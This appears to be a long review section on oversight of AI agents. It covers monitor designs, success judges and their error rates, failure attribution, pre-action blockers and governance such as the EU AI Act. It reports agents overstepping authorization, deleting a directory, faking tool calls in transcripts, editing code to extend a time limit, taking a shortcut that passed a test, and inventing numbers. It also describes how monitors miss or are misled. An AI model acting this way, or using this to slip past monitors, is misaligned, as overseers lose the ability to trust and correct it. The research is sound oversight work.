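Most monitors are language models with a prompt. The simplest design puts the whole trace into the prompt and asks whether the agent succeeded, but long runs may not fit. When Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, tried this with three leading models, they had to leave out 23% to 29% of the traces from software tasks because of their length. Designers therefore split the work:

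- **By step.** In the system that Madvil and colleagues built, a model scores each step from 1 to 5 on questions such as whether the reasoning was sound. A score below a set threshold fails the step, and by default one failed step fails the whole run.
- **By requirement.** The monitor works through a rubric, a list of the task's requirements, and looks for evidence on each.
- **By search.** The trace stays outside the prompt, and the model retrieves only the parts it needs.

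*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a monitor developed at Scale AI that combines a rubric with search. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on saving for a house. The agent replies, "Done—report updated", after a run of 51 recorded events. One rubric item requires the Amazon total in the report to match the account data. Sauron finds $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the log, so it marks the item as unmet. A separate check compares each of Sauron's claims with the original record before the claim can count toward a verdict.

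Who reads an alert depends on the system. When Claude Code's monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and usually tries something else. OpenAI's monitoring of its own research models has more stages, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, and automated investigators examine the reasoning and tool calls behind anything unusual. High-priority alerts page security and research staff, who must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it watches.

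### Judging whether a run succeeded

In research on success judges, a "false positive" is usually a failed run that the judge marks as successful, which an overseer looking for errors would count as a missed error.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three automated judges' verdicts with people's verdicts on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. The WebVoyager judge reads screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge reads the list of actions and the screenshots it rates most relevant. The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built, writes a rubric before it sees the run and then selects screenshots separately for each requirement.

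| Judge | Model | Failed runs passed (140 runs / 106 runs) | Successful runs failed (140 runs / 106 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

The older judges missed a lot of failures, but much of the improvement since then comes from newer models. Switching the WebVoyager judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 cut the share of failures it missed from 45% to 10% on the first set, although it also rejected many more successful runs. When the judges used the same model, the Universal Verifier still missed the fewest failures on both sets, 1% on the first and 8% on the second. The 8% is probably a better guide, because Rosset and colleagues used the first set to develop the verifier.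 The verifier also rejects almost a third of successful runs, so an overseer who rechecked every run it rejected would often find nothing wrong.

Further progress may be hard to measure because people disagree about what counts as success. On the second set, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators and 0.58 between the Universal Verifier and the annotators. Rosset and colleagues also reviewed 30 runs that experts had marked as successful for another benchmark, and considered eight of them failures.

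Automated judges seem to assess long tasks better when they check each requirement separately. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 web tasks that span several sites, with about six requirements each. In 93% of 120 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, a judge that checked each requirement separately agreed with people about whether the run had succeeded (a kappa of 0.85). A judge that gave one verdict on the whole run agreed with them in 75% (a kappa of 0.51). The comparison gives the first judge an advantage, because the people also rated the runs one requirement at a time. A list of requirements can also miss problems that nobody thought to include, such as an unwanted warranty in the shopping cart. The Universal Verifier makes a separate pass through each run to look for such side effects.

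*VeriCUA* (2026) describes another approach, a judge that inspects the application itself before deciding what to check. It passed 7.7% of failed runs on a set of phone tasks and 13.9% on a set of desktop tasks, about half the rates of a judge that relied on screenshots (15.4% and 27.9%). But it gave no verdict on about a fifth of the runs, and counting those as failures helps keep its miss rate low.

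### Finding the step that went wrong

A check can judge a task's outcome correctly and still miss serious damage. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then finished the build, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

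A monitor has to work through a run to find the faulty step, which researchers define in different ways. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which defines it as the earliest step where a correction would have turned failure into success. Rahman and colleagues define it as the first decision that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and that led away from any solution. *TRAIL* (2025) marks every error, for a total of 841 in 148 traces.

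Early methods performed poorly. In 2025, the best one found the exact step where the error occurred in 8.8% of runs by Who&When's hand-built teams of agents. *FALAT* (2026), which traces how later steps depend on earlier ones, raised this to 29.1%, and reached 46.0% on automatically generated teams. It identified the responsible agent in 73% of the hand-built runs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that finding the agent is easier than finding the step, because one agent may act many times in a run.

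| Test | Method | What the score measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built teams | Best method in 2025 | Exact step found | 8.8% |
| Who&When, hand-built teams | *FALAT*, 2026 | Exact step found | 29.1% |
| Software runs of Rahman and colleagues | Best of six leading models, 2026 | First mistake found | 26.8% |
| Computer-use runs of Rahman and colleagues | Best of six leading models, 2026 | First mistake found | 32.3% |
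| TRAIL, software tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro on the whole trace, 2025 | Flagged steps that contain a marked error | 23.8% |
| TRAIL, software tasks | Madvil and colleagues, step by step, 2026 | Flagged steps that contain a marked error | 86.0% |

The 86% is less impressive than it looks next to the other figures because it measures precision, which doesn't show how many errors the system missed. Sanayei and colleagues also report a "location accuracy", but theirs is the share of marked errors found. *CatchBench* (2026) warns of similar mismatches between results on Who&When.

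Still, splitting the run clearly helped. GPT-5.4 scored 86% when it judged the steps separately and 7% when it read the whole trace at once. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells software for evaluating AI. They also found faults in TRAIL's labels. In one trace, an agent made the same malformed call several times, and the annotators blamed the tool for two of these errors and the model for the next two.

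Judging each step separately can miss problems that span the whole run. In one example, an agent needed two airflow measurements from a video and never found them. The step-by-step checks caught a malformed call that the whole-run checks missed, but only the whole-run checks detected that the agent had found no relevant evidence and had kept repeating actions that failed.

Someone debugging a finished run may need only the error's approximate location. In *DeFA* (2026), a simple method that checked steps one after another found the exact step in 27% of Who&When runs, but came within three steps in 61%. Preventing damage is harder, because a warning after the error may come too late. The method in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) came within five steps of the error in either direction in 73% of runs, but pointed to the error itself or one of the three steps before it in only 50%. Repetition alone does not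 solve the problem, since asking the same underlying model 40 times and taking the most common answer found the exact step in just 30% of runs.

Training helps more, at least on familiar kinds of agent. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout on their labelled runs, and it found first mistakes more accurately than the six much larger models. Using Scout to choose the best of several attempts at each task raised success on a set of command-line tasks from 82% to 90%. A trained locator in *RecordRoute* (2026) found the exact step of the error in 82% of runs on tasks it had not seen in training. On agent frameworks it had not seen, it found the step in 49% of runs, the same as always naming the last step.

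A monitor's score needs to be compared with that of a trivial guess. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) made this comparison on TRAIL, where always guessing that the error is in the middle step is right in 10% of research traces and 3% of software traces. GPT-4o never identified the exact step, but it is an old model and received only limited information about each step.

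### Blocking an action before it runs

A monitor that checks actions before they run has less to read than one that reviews a finished run, but it has to decide within seconds and cannot see the consequences. In Claude Code, the monitor doesn't check read-only actions or file edits inside the project folder. A fast filter checks everything else, such as shell commands, and answers only yes or no. If it flags an action, the same model reasons about the action before making the final decision.

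Anthropic tested both stages on its employees' tool calls, on invented attempts to leak data, and on real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user had authorized.

| Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

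The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorized by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

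In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the monitor caught 89% of them, while the testers caught 13.6%. The monitor's catch rate did not fall as sessions got longer. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the 17% miss rate is a better guide to ambiguous cases.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions.

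OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. A separate agent reviews its requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration based on OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713. After four of the seven refusals, Codex finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asks the user.

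In tests with invented cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions, but that rate applies only to actions that reach it. According to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewer does not check routine actions already allowed in the sandbox, so in the illustration it does not check 93% of the agent's actions. If the agent deletes the wrong file in a folder it is allowed to edit, the reviewer can't refuse the deletion. Trębacz and colleagues also found cases in which the reviewer could be misled into approving a command, and they say it does not guarantee security.

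Both companies tested their own products. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers do not disclose what share of their internal agents' activity they monitor, and suggests that outside evaluators verify the accuracy figures developers report.

### 585 alerts for 90 errors

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 steps, 100 of which are errors. A monitor catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the good steps. It raises 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones (5% of 9,900), so only about 15% of its 585 alerts are real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the company spends almost 49 hours finding 90 errors.

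Catching every error would hardly raise the share of alerts that are real errors, because 100 of 595 is still only 17%. Reducing false alarms would raise it much more. The table applies Anthropic's rates for overeager and harmless actions to the same 10,000 steps. It is only an illustration, since those rates come from different sets of actions.

| Monitor | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Time to check all alerts |
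|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90 | 495 | 15% | 49 hours |
| Fast filter alone | 93 | 842 | 10% | 78 hours |
| Both stages | 83 | 40 | 67% | 10 hours |

The second stage misses ten more errors and saves 68 hours of checking. Whether that is a good trade depends on what an error costs. OpenAI, which accepted a slightly lower hit rate in its code reviewer in return for fewer false alarms, expresses the value of an alert as:

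*P*(correct) × *C*(saved) − *C*(verification) − *P*(incorrect) × *C*(false alarm)

*C*(saved) is the harm that a correct alert prevents, *C*(verification) is the effort of checking it, and *C*(false alarm) is the further damage from a wrong alert. If that further damage is zero and checking takes five minutes, an alert from the monitor in the example is worth reading only if catching a real error would save more than about 32 minutes. With both stages, the figure falls to about seven minutes. Catching an error that deletes a customer's data would easily save more than either figure, but catching a badly named variable wouldn't.

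The example assumes that errors occur independently, but real errors cluster. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. The 100 errors might therefore come from a few runs, and a monitor that grouped its alerts by run would give people much less to read.

### Which records help a monitor

Sanayei and colleagues compared monitors that had access to different records. The monitors all used GPT-5.6 Sol and were tested on 2,586 requirements from 100 runs by a personal assistant agent. People had judged about 30% of the requirements unmet. The F1 scores measure how well each monitor detected the unmet requirements.

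| Monitor | Final state of the system | Log of the run | F1, all requirements | F1, requirements about the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | No | No | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Gandalf | Yes | No | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Yes | Yes | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Sauron | Yes | Yes | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Autorubric, which saw only the agent's response, did much worse than every monitor that could inspect the result except Agent-as-a-Judge. Agent-as-a-Judge had access to everything and still scored lowest, so a monitor also has to use its records well. Sauron's advantage over Gandalf was largest for requirements about what the agent did, such as consulting a bank account before reporting a balance, because many such actions don't change the final state. In a separate test with 637 pairs of runs, Sauron caught 97% of planted faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs. It also did better than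 competing monitors that had the full log. Planted faults may be easier to recognize than natural ones.

The evidence on screenshots is less clear. Rosset and colleagues attribute their verifier's advantage to how it selects screenshots for each requirement, but it also used rubrics, which the other judges lacked. They estimate that better rubrics alone produced about half of the improvement during development. Screenshots are useful for checking what an agent wrote. In one run, the verifier detected that the agent had copied a brand name as "Caron" when the page showed "Cardon".

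A monitor can do worse when it is given more text. Claude Code's monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the results of its calls. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, and the results because they may contain hidden instructions. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results, the monitor did worse on overeager actions. When the monitor saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

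In other research, reading an agent's reasoning improved detection, so monitors that read it and monitors that don't may suit different problems. Reasoning can expose a bad intention behind an innocent-looking action, while a monitor that ignores it can still catch a dangerous command that the agent has explained persuasively. Removing the results can also hide errors. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

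Facts that don't come from the agent seem safer to add to a monitor's input. After outside testers found attacks that got past its monitor, Anthropic improved the monitor mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The monitor's miss rate on the testers' attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Automated monitors that read agents' transcripts rely on those transcripts being accurate. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, OpenAI's agents learned to fake their tool calls in the incident involving Hugging Face, so the commands and outputs in the transcripts no longer matched what the agents had done. A monitor reading only those transcripts would have been checking a false record. The log kept by the system the agents were acting on would have been a better source.

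### Shared blind spots

Anthropic uses a Claude model to check Claude agents, and OpenAI uses a GPT model to check Codex. A monitor that misjudges the same things as the agent will approve errors it should catch. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) mentions this as a possible weakness, but neither that study nor the others here tested it. A direct test would give the same runs to a monitor from the agent's model family and to an equally capable one from another family.

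In Anthropic's account of its monitor's misses, the agent treated a vague request as permission for a drastic action, and the monitor then made the same mistake. This may be because models from the same company tend to make similar mistakes, but another company's model might have made this one too, since the request was ambiguous.

Some of a monitor's apparent blind spots arise because it sees too little of the run. In the run with the airflow measurements, the agent invented two numbers for its final answer. The judge of this last step gave it a low score but wrote that the answer "correctly represents the CFM values" (CFM is a unit of airflow). A check of the whole run found that the agent had made the numbers up. Any company's leading model could make the same error if it saw only the answer.

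People do not necessarily catch the errors that a monitor misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the monitor missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only six of those 116. Having the testers review everything as well would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. More attentive reviewers would presumably have caught more.

### People working with a monitor

Xu and colleagues tested whether people and a model do better together. They used GPT-5-mini, a small model, more than 420 people recruited online, and 1,886 questions about facts, long documents, specialist knowledge and signs of deception. On the test questions, the model was right 69% of the time and the people's majority answer was right 50% of the time. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of questions. Sending people the questions on which the model was unsure raised overall accuracy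 by just 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

On a set of questions where the model had low confidence, some participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 28.4% for people without help and 37.7% for the model alone. The help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. People adopted the model's correct suggestions but seldom overrode its errors. They also tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right.

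The participants were not experts, and most of the questions were not about agents. An engineer who knows the system might override a monitor more often. Still, the result fits the Microsoft studies of finished runs, in which people became more confident in wrong answers when a checklist marked the requirements as met.

In a task closer to agent oversight, Rosset and colleagues had outside annotators judge each run before and after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons. The annotators changed 16.6% of their judgments about the outcome, nearly always from success to failure, after the verifier pointed to a problem they had missed. This is encouraging because the verifier seldom passes a failed run. But it also rejects many good ones, and without an independent answer key, the study could not determine how many of the changes were simply deference.

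If a monitor shows its evidence, people don't have to rely on its verdict alone. Sauron includes a receipt with each verdict that lists the records it used, so a reviewer could compare the two Amazon totals without trusting Sauron's conclusion. Sanayei and colleagues did not test whether these receipts help people catch Sauron's mistakes.

Xu and colleagues also tried having the model split each question into smaller ones and pass those it was unsure about to people. This helped with long documents and factual searches, but not with detecting deception. Given a conversation in which an AI offering gardening advice might have been acting suspiciously, the model produced questions about the gardening but sent people none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

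## Visibility as a legal or organizational requirement

Until now, developers and the companies that use agents have mostly decided for themselves what overseers can see. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will require some visibility, but only for certain uses of AI and not before December 2027.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act places most duties on providers, the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name. It places fewer on deployers, the organizations that use the system in their work.

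*Article 12* requires providers to design high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must help people identify risky situations, check how the system performs on the market, and monitor it in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. For any other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. With an agent, that includes deciding whether to log the arguments of each tool call.

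Article 19 requires logs to be kept for at least six months, according to Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, the documentation for a tool that assembles such records. A log kept that long would still have existed when the accountant found the shop's double refund after 60 days.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The article doesn't specify how quickly any of this has to happen.

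Deployers' duties come mainly from Article 26. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system as those instructions describe, and suspend it if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that there is a gap between providers' and deployers' duties. Providers must either build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. But the deployer's general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight, and its duty to monitor requires only passive observation. On this reading, a provider could specify a second reviewer for every rejected job applicant, and the deployer could fail to appoint one without clearly breaking the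 law. A court might read the duty to follow instructions more broadly.

### Which agents the Act covers, and when

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for one of the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

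Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants probably would be high-risk, while the agents that refund $40 for a lamp or fix a gym's billing code probably would not, although their mistakes cost money. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone whose browser agent does the family shopping has no duties as an overseer. The Act classifies systems by intended purpose, which is awkward for a general agent that might both rank applicants and book travel. Gardhouse and colleagues find little guidance on this.

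The duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the date for the Annex III areas moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028. EU lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards were late and national bodies to assess compliance were slow to be set up. They did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26.

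A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Coding and browser agents change often, so the exemption may not last long for them, depending on what counts as a significant change.

The amendment's list of codes for the organizations that assess compliance includes "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies that no other code covers. It also requires the European Commission's guidelines on applying the Act to cover Article 26. This change is more useful for overseers because the guidelines could settle whether deployers must put a provider's oversight measures into practice.

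### Standards and guidance

Because the articles are so general, much depends on technical standards. These are voluntary, but following them is recognized evidence of compliance. *Article 14 AI Act*, a guide by the consultancy ADVISORI, identifies EN 18229-1 as the forthcoming European standard on how providers and deployers can implement human oversight. The draft standard also covers logging, and international standards bodies have been preparing a separate standard for AI system logs, ISO/IEC 24970.

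Gardhouse and colleagues expected the European standards in the last quarter of 2026. They warn that industry representatives make up most of the committee writing them, and that existing standards don't yet reflect what is distinctive about agents.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organizations to require human approval at set checkpoints, triggered by high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, or user-defined limits. The framework also recommends tracking each agent's behaviour individually. A case study applying it to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, adds that a kill switch should run in a separate part of the system that the agent can't tamper with.

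The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes legibility among ten principles for managing agents. Legibility means presenting an agent's plans, choice of tools and intermediate steps in terms that deployers, users and affected outsiders can understand. The Consensus distinguishes this from auditability, which means that authorized people can reconstruct what the agent did. For example, a log of 10,000 correct entries could be auditable even if no one found it legible.

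The Consensus suggests that developers make agents legible by combining plan summaries, tool records and signs of whether the agent followed its rules. Deployers would decide which consequential actions to flag as they happen. The tool records are essential because a summary written by the agent can be easy to read but wrong.

The table compares these texts by whether they call for a record, a readable record, or a person who can act on it in time.

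| Text | Record | Readable record | Person who can act in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Yes, for at least six months | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Indirectly, through monitoring | Yes, as far as proportionate | A way to stop the system, but no time limit |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Yes | No | A competent person with authority, but no response time |
| Singapore's framework and the Singapore Consensus (both voluntary) | Yes | Yes | Approval before sensitive actions, and a way to interrupt |

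A harder test of these provisions is whether they would help an overseer answer the questions that a drone pilot has to answer by looking at the aircraft. A log that complies with Article 12 might not show which account or folder the agent is acting on. Article 14 and the legibility principle should both help to show what state the agent is in, and the legibility principle should also show what it plans to do next. Singapore's approval points are more useful than the AI Act's log for judging whether the agent is about to cause harm, because they come before the action. The provisions cover other changes around the agent least well. For example, none of them would clearly require anyone to show the overseer that a colleague has added files to the folder the agent is emptying.

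### What developers disclose

A company choosing an agent can't easily find out how well it could oversee one. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which documents the technical and safety features of deployed agents, found that most developers share little information about safety and evaluations.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* reviewed 63 public documents about agents and recorded whether each described certain functions clearly, partly or not clearly enough to tell.

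| Function | Clearly described | Partly described |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 |
| Limits on the agent's authority | 17 | 38 |
| Checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| Independent check of the result | 4 | 36 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 | 38 |
| Way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

The review set strict criteria for a clear description of a safeguard. It counted a general promise of human review as a checkpoint only if the document explained when the review happened and for which actions. It did not automatically treat a model's check of its own work as independent, and it did not count retrying a failed task as recovery. Many documents mentioned such safeguards without enough detail for a reader to know what they would do.

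The review is only a rough guide to what developers disclose. Of the 63 documents, 46 were research papers, which seldom have a reason to explain how a customer could dispute a refund. The selection favoured detailed documents, and one person did most of the classification, with no independent second rating. The other 17, which included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks, showed a similar pattern. Eleven clearly described tools and nine described traces, while only one described a checkpoint and none described recovery. Developers may also have controls that they don't write about.

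The gap matters most to people who never chose to use the agent. Thirty of the documents clearly acknowledged effects on third parties, such as a passenger whose booking an agent cancels. Only one clearly described a way to challenge a decision, and it was about contestable AI in general rather than a working agent. The passenger would have no access to the trace and might not know that an agent was involved.

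### The case for a requirement

The simplest argument for requiring visibility is that people cannot correct errors they cannot detect. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) gives an example from a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speeds and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent the group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the result passed the test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had produced the result. With another group of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

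Records also help establish responsibility. Passi and Singh warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A record of what the overseer's screen showed, and when, could help establish whether the overseer had a fair chance of noticing the problem. It would also help people contest a decision. The AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a meaningful explanation, which would be hard to provide without a record.

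Passi and Singh doubt that companies will provide enough visibility without a law. Adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what an agent has done, and the market tends to reward agents that finish work without interruptions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* observes that developers mostly measure success by task outcomes such as speed and accuracy. Buyers can easily compare the speed of two agents but will struggle to compare how often overseers catch each agent's mistakes.

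### The case against

One objection is that people can't keep up with agents. Passi and Singh describe a study in which Magentic-One, a team of five agents, had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages with a total of 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, reading them would take half an hour, far longer than most people would spend checking the answer on a map. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 naively assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time, and that stopping or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

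This is a strong objection to making a person watch every step, but a weaker one to keeping records or holding certain actions for approval. The harness can pause the agent until a person answers, however fast the agent works. Reviewers can handle only so many prompts, so a workable rule would have to select which actions need a person's attention, as Singapore's framework does.

Like any detailed log, these records also pose a privacy risk, and a minimum retention period prolongs it. Only nine of the 63 documents in *When Agents Act Unwatched* clearly addressed the problem. The paper suggests using a shared identifier to link each reader's limited view to one underlying record of the action. A traveller disputing a cancelled ticket would see the cancellation, the authority the agent had claimed and the organization responsible, but not the other passengers' data. Fewer people would see the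 full record, although somebody would still have to store it securely.

A visible record can also create false assurance. The paper argues that showing users an agent's actions can make delegation seem legitimate while leaving them to prove and repair errors they can no longer prevent. The Microsoft study with the green ticks gives this worry some experimental support. A legal requirement could worsen the problem if companies treated an approved display as proof of effective oversight. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) therefore recommends that rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not just the presence of a reviewer.

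Better records alone won't prevent false assurance, because it comes from how people respond to a display. This objection applies most to rules that specify only what the screen must contain, and least to rules that require evidence of caught errors.

### Limiting what agents can do

If watching agents is difficult, it may be better to limit the harm they can cause. A company can give an agent only the permissions it needs, isolate it from other systems, and make its actions reversible. Passi and Singh treat such limits as part of steering, the work people do before a run. These limits include restrictions on which folders and outside services an agent can reach, and caps on computing time or tool calls.

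Limits have a big advantage over supervision because they work even when nobody is paying attention. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it overnight, when nobody is monitoring it. But limits only reduce the need to see what an agent is doing.

An agent can do harm even within its limits. Suppose the shop lets its agent issue up to 20 refunds a day, of up to $50 each. The agent can then wrongly pay out at most $1,000 a day. If someone notices the problem after a week, the shop loses at most $7,000, but if nobody notices for a year, it could lose $365,000. With this limit, the overseer may not need to see each refund as it happens, but does need to see the totals often enough to catch a problem early.

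Limits can also fail. While testing The AI Scientist, a system for automating research, the company Sakana AI found that when an experiment ran past its time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A limit doesn't reliably constrain an agent that can rewrite it, so somebody has to check that the limits still hold. Feng and colleagues propose that interfaces show the health of an agent's sandbox, such as how old it is and whether anything has leaked out. Few systems do this, and a poor measure could make a broken sandbox look safe.

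An agent's error can be reversed only if somebody notices it in time. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that returning a system to a safe state requires a clearly defined safe state, which may not exist after a consequential action. They add that automatic kill switches work only for events that someone has anticipated. Reversal can also be incomplete. *When Agents Act Unwatched* notes that restoring a code repository doesn't recall a message the agent has already sent, and that a non-refundable ticket may require compensation rather than reversal.

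Limits and visibility therefore work best together. Tight permissions and easy reversal let overseers check less often and look mainly at attempts to cross a boundary. Overseers need to monitor permitted actions much more closely when those actions are hard to undo.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight needs four things at once:

- **Knowledge:** the overseer understands what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and which controls are available.
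- **Observation:** the overseer can see and interpret its actions, assumptions and intermediate results as well as its final output.
- **Control:** the overseer can direct the agent, for example by restricting its tools or ruling out certain actions.
- **Intervention:** the overseer can pause, redirect, undo or stop the work before an error spreads.

Timely intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control. A pause button doesn't help an overseer who can't tell when to press it. In the systems Passi and Singh observed, developers focused mostly on intervention, and sometimes on control, but neglected knowledge and observation.

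In another example from the same laboratory, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly's legs alternate, so two lines that did not alternate would show immediately that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot is more useful than a long log, but using it this way requires knowing how flies walk.

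The plot would not show every error, though. One programming language numbers the first item in a list 0, while another numbers it 1. If the agent mixes them up, every label shifts by one video frame, but the program runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible. An overseer who knows about this kind of mistake can check for it, but one who only watches the plot will probably miss it.

Passi and Singh call for "actionable" rather than exhaustive transparency, with displays that highlight signs of failure while the overseer can still intervene. This seems right, but their fieldwork doesn't establish how well such displays work. The laboratory's researchers examined outputs and traces after the runs instead of watching agents continuously, so the examples show what an expert can recognize but not how quickly a busy overseer would act on it.

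Article 14 of the AI Act covers all four of the framework's conditions in some form, but it leaves out overseers' need for enough time. Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers support, according to ADVISORI. That support might include time, but the article doesn't specify how much. Passi and Singh recommend that organizations assign oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and subject knowledge to intervene. They also want deployers to have access to incident records and independent review. Much of what an overseer can see depends on the developer. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act doesn't require model developers to disclose enough for the companies building on their models to support close oversight.

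### Regulating the interface

Feng and colleagues propose regulating the screens through which people supervise agents. They identified six features that regulators could require:

1. a visible sequence of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions
2. ways to interrupt the agent or take over from it
3. a watch mode for sensitive sites
4. rules that users can set, such as when the agent must ask for approval
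5. a memory that users can inspect and edit
6. a sandbox, with information about its condition.

Governments already regulate interfaces in other fields. Several require marketing emails to include a one-click unsubscribe button, and others require websites to work for people with disabilities. Feng and colleagues argue that requiring an interface feature forces developers to build the function behind it. An agent can't offer a working takeover button, for example, unless it can hand over control cleanly.

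Regulation could also stop developers from removing a useful feature because it is inconvenient or performs badly in a commercial test. Such features can disappear. The help page for OpenAI's newer cloud browser, for example, doesn't describe a watch mode. Feng and colleagues recommend that regulation start with the features companies have least reason to provide voluntarily. Many companies already display an agent's reasoning, so information about the sandbox would be a better first target.

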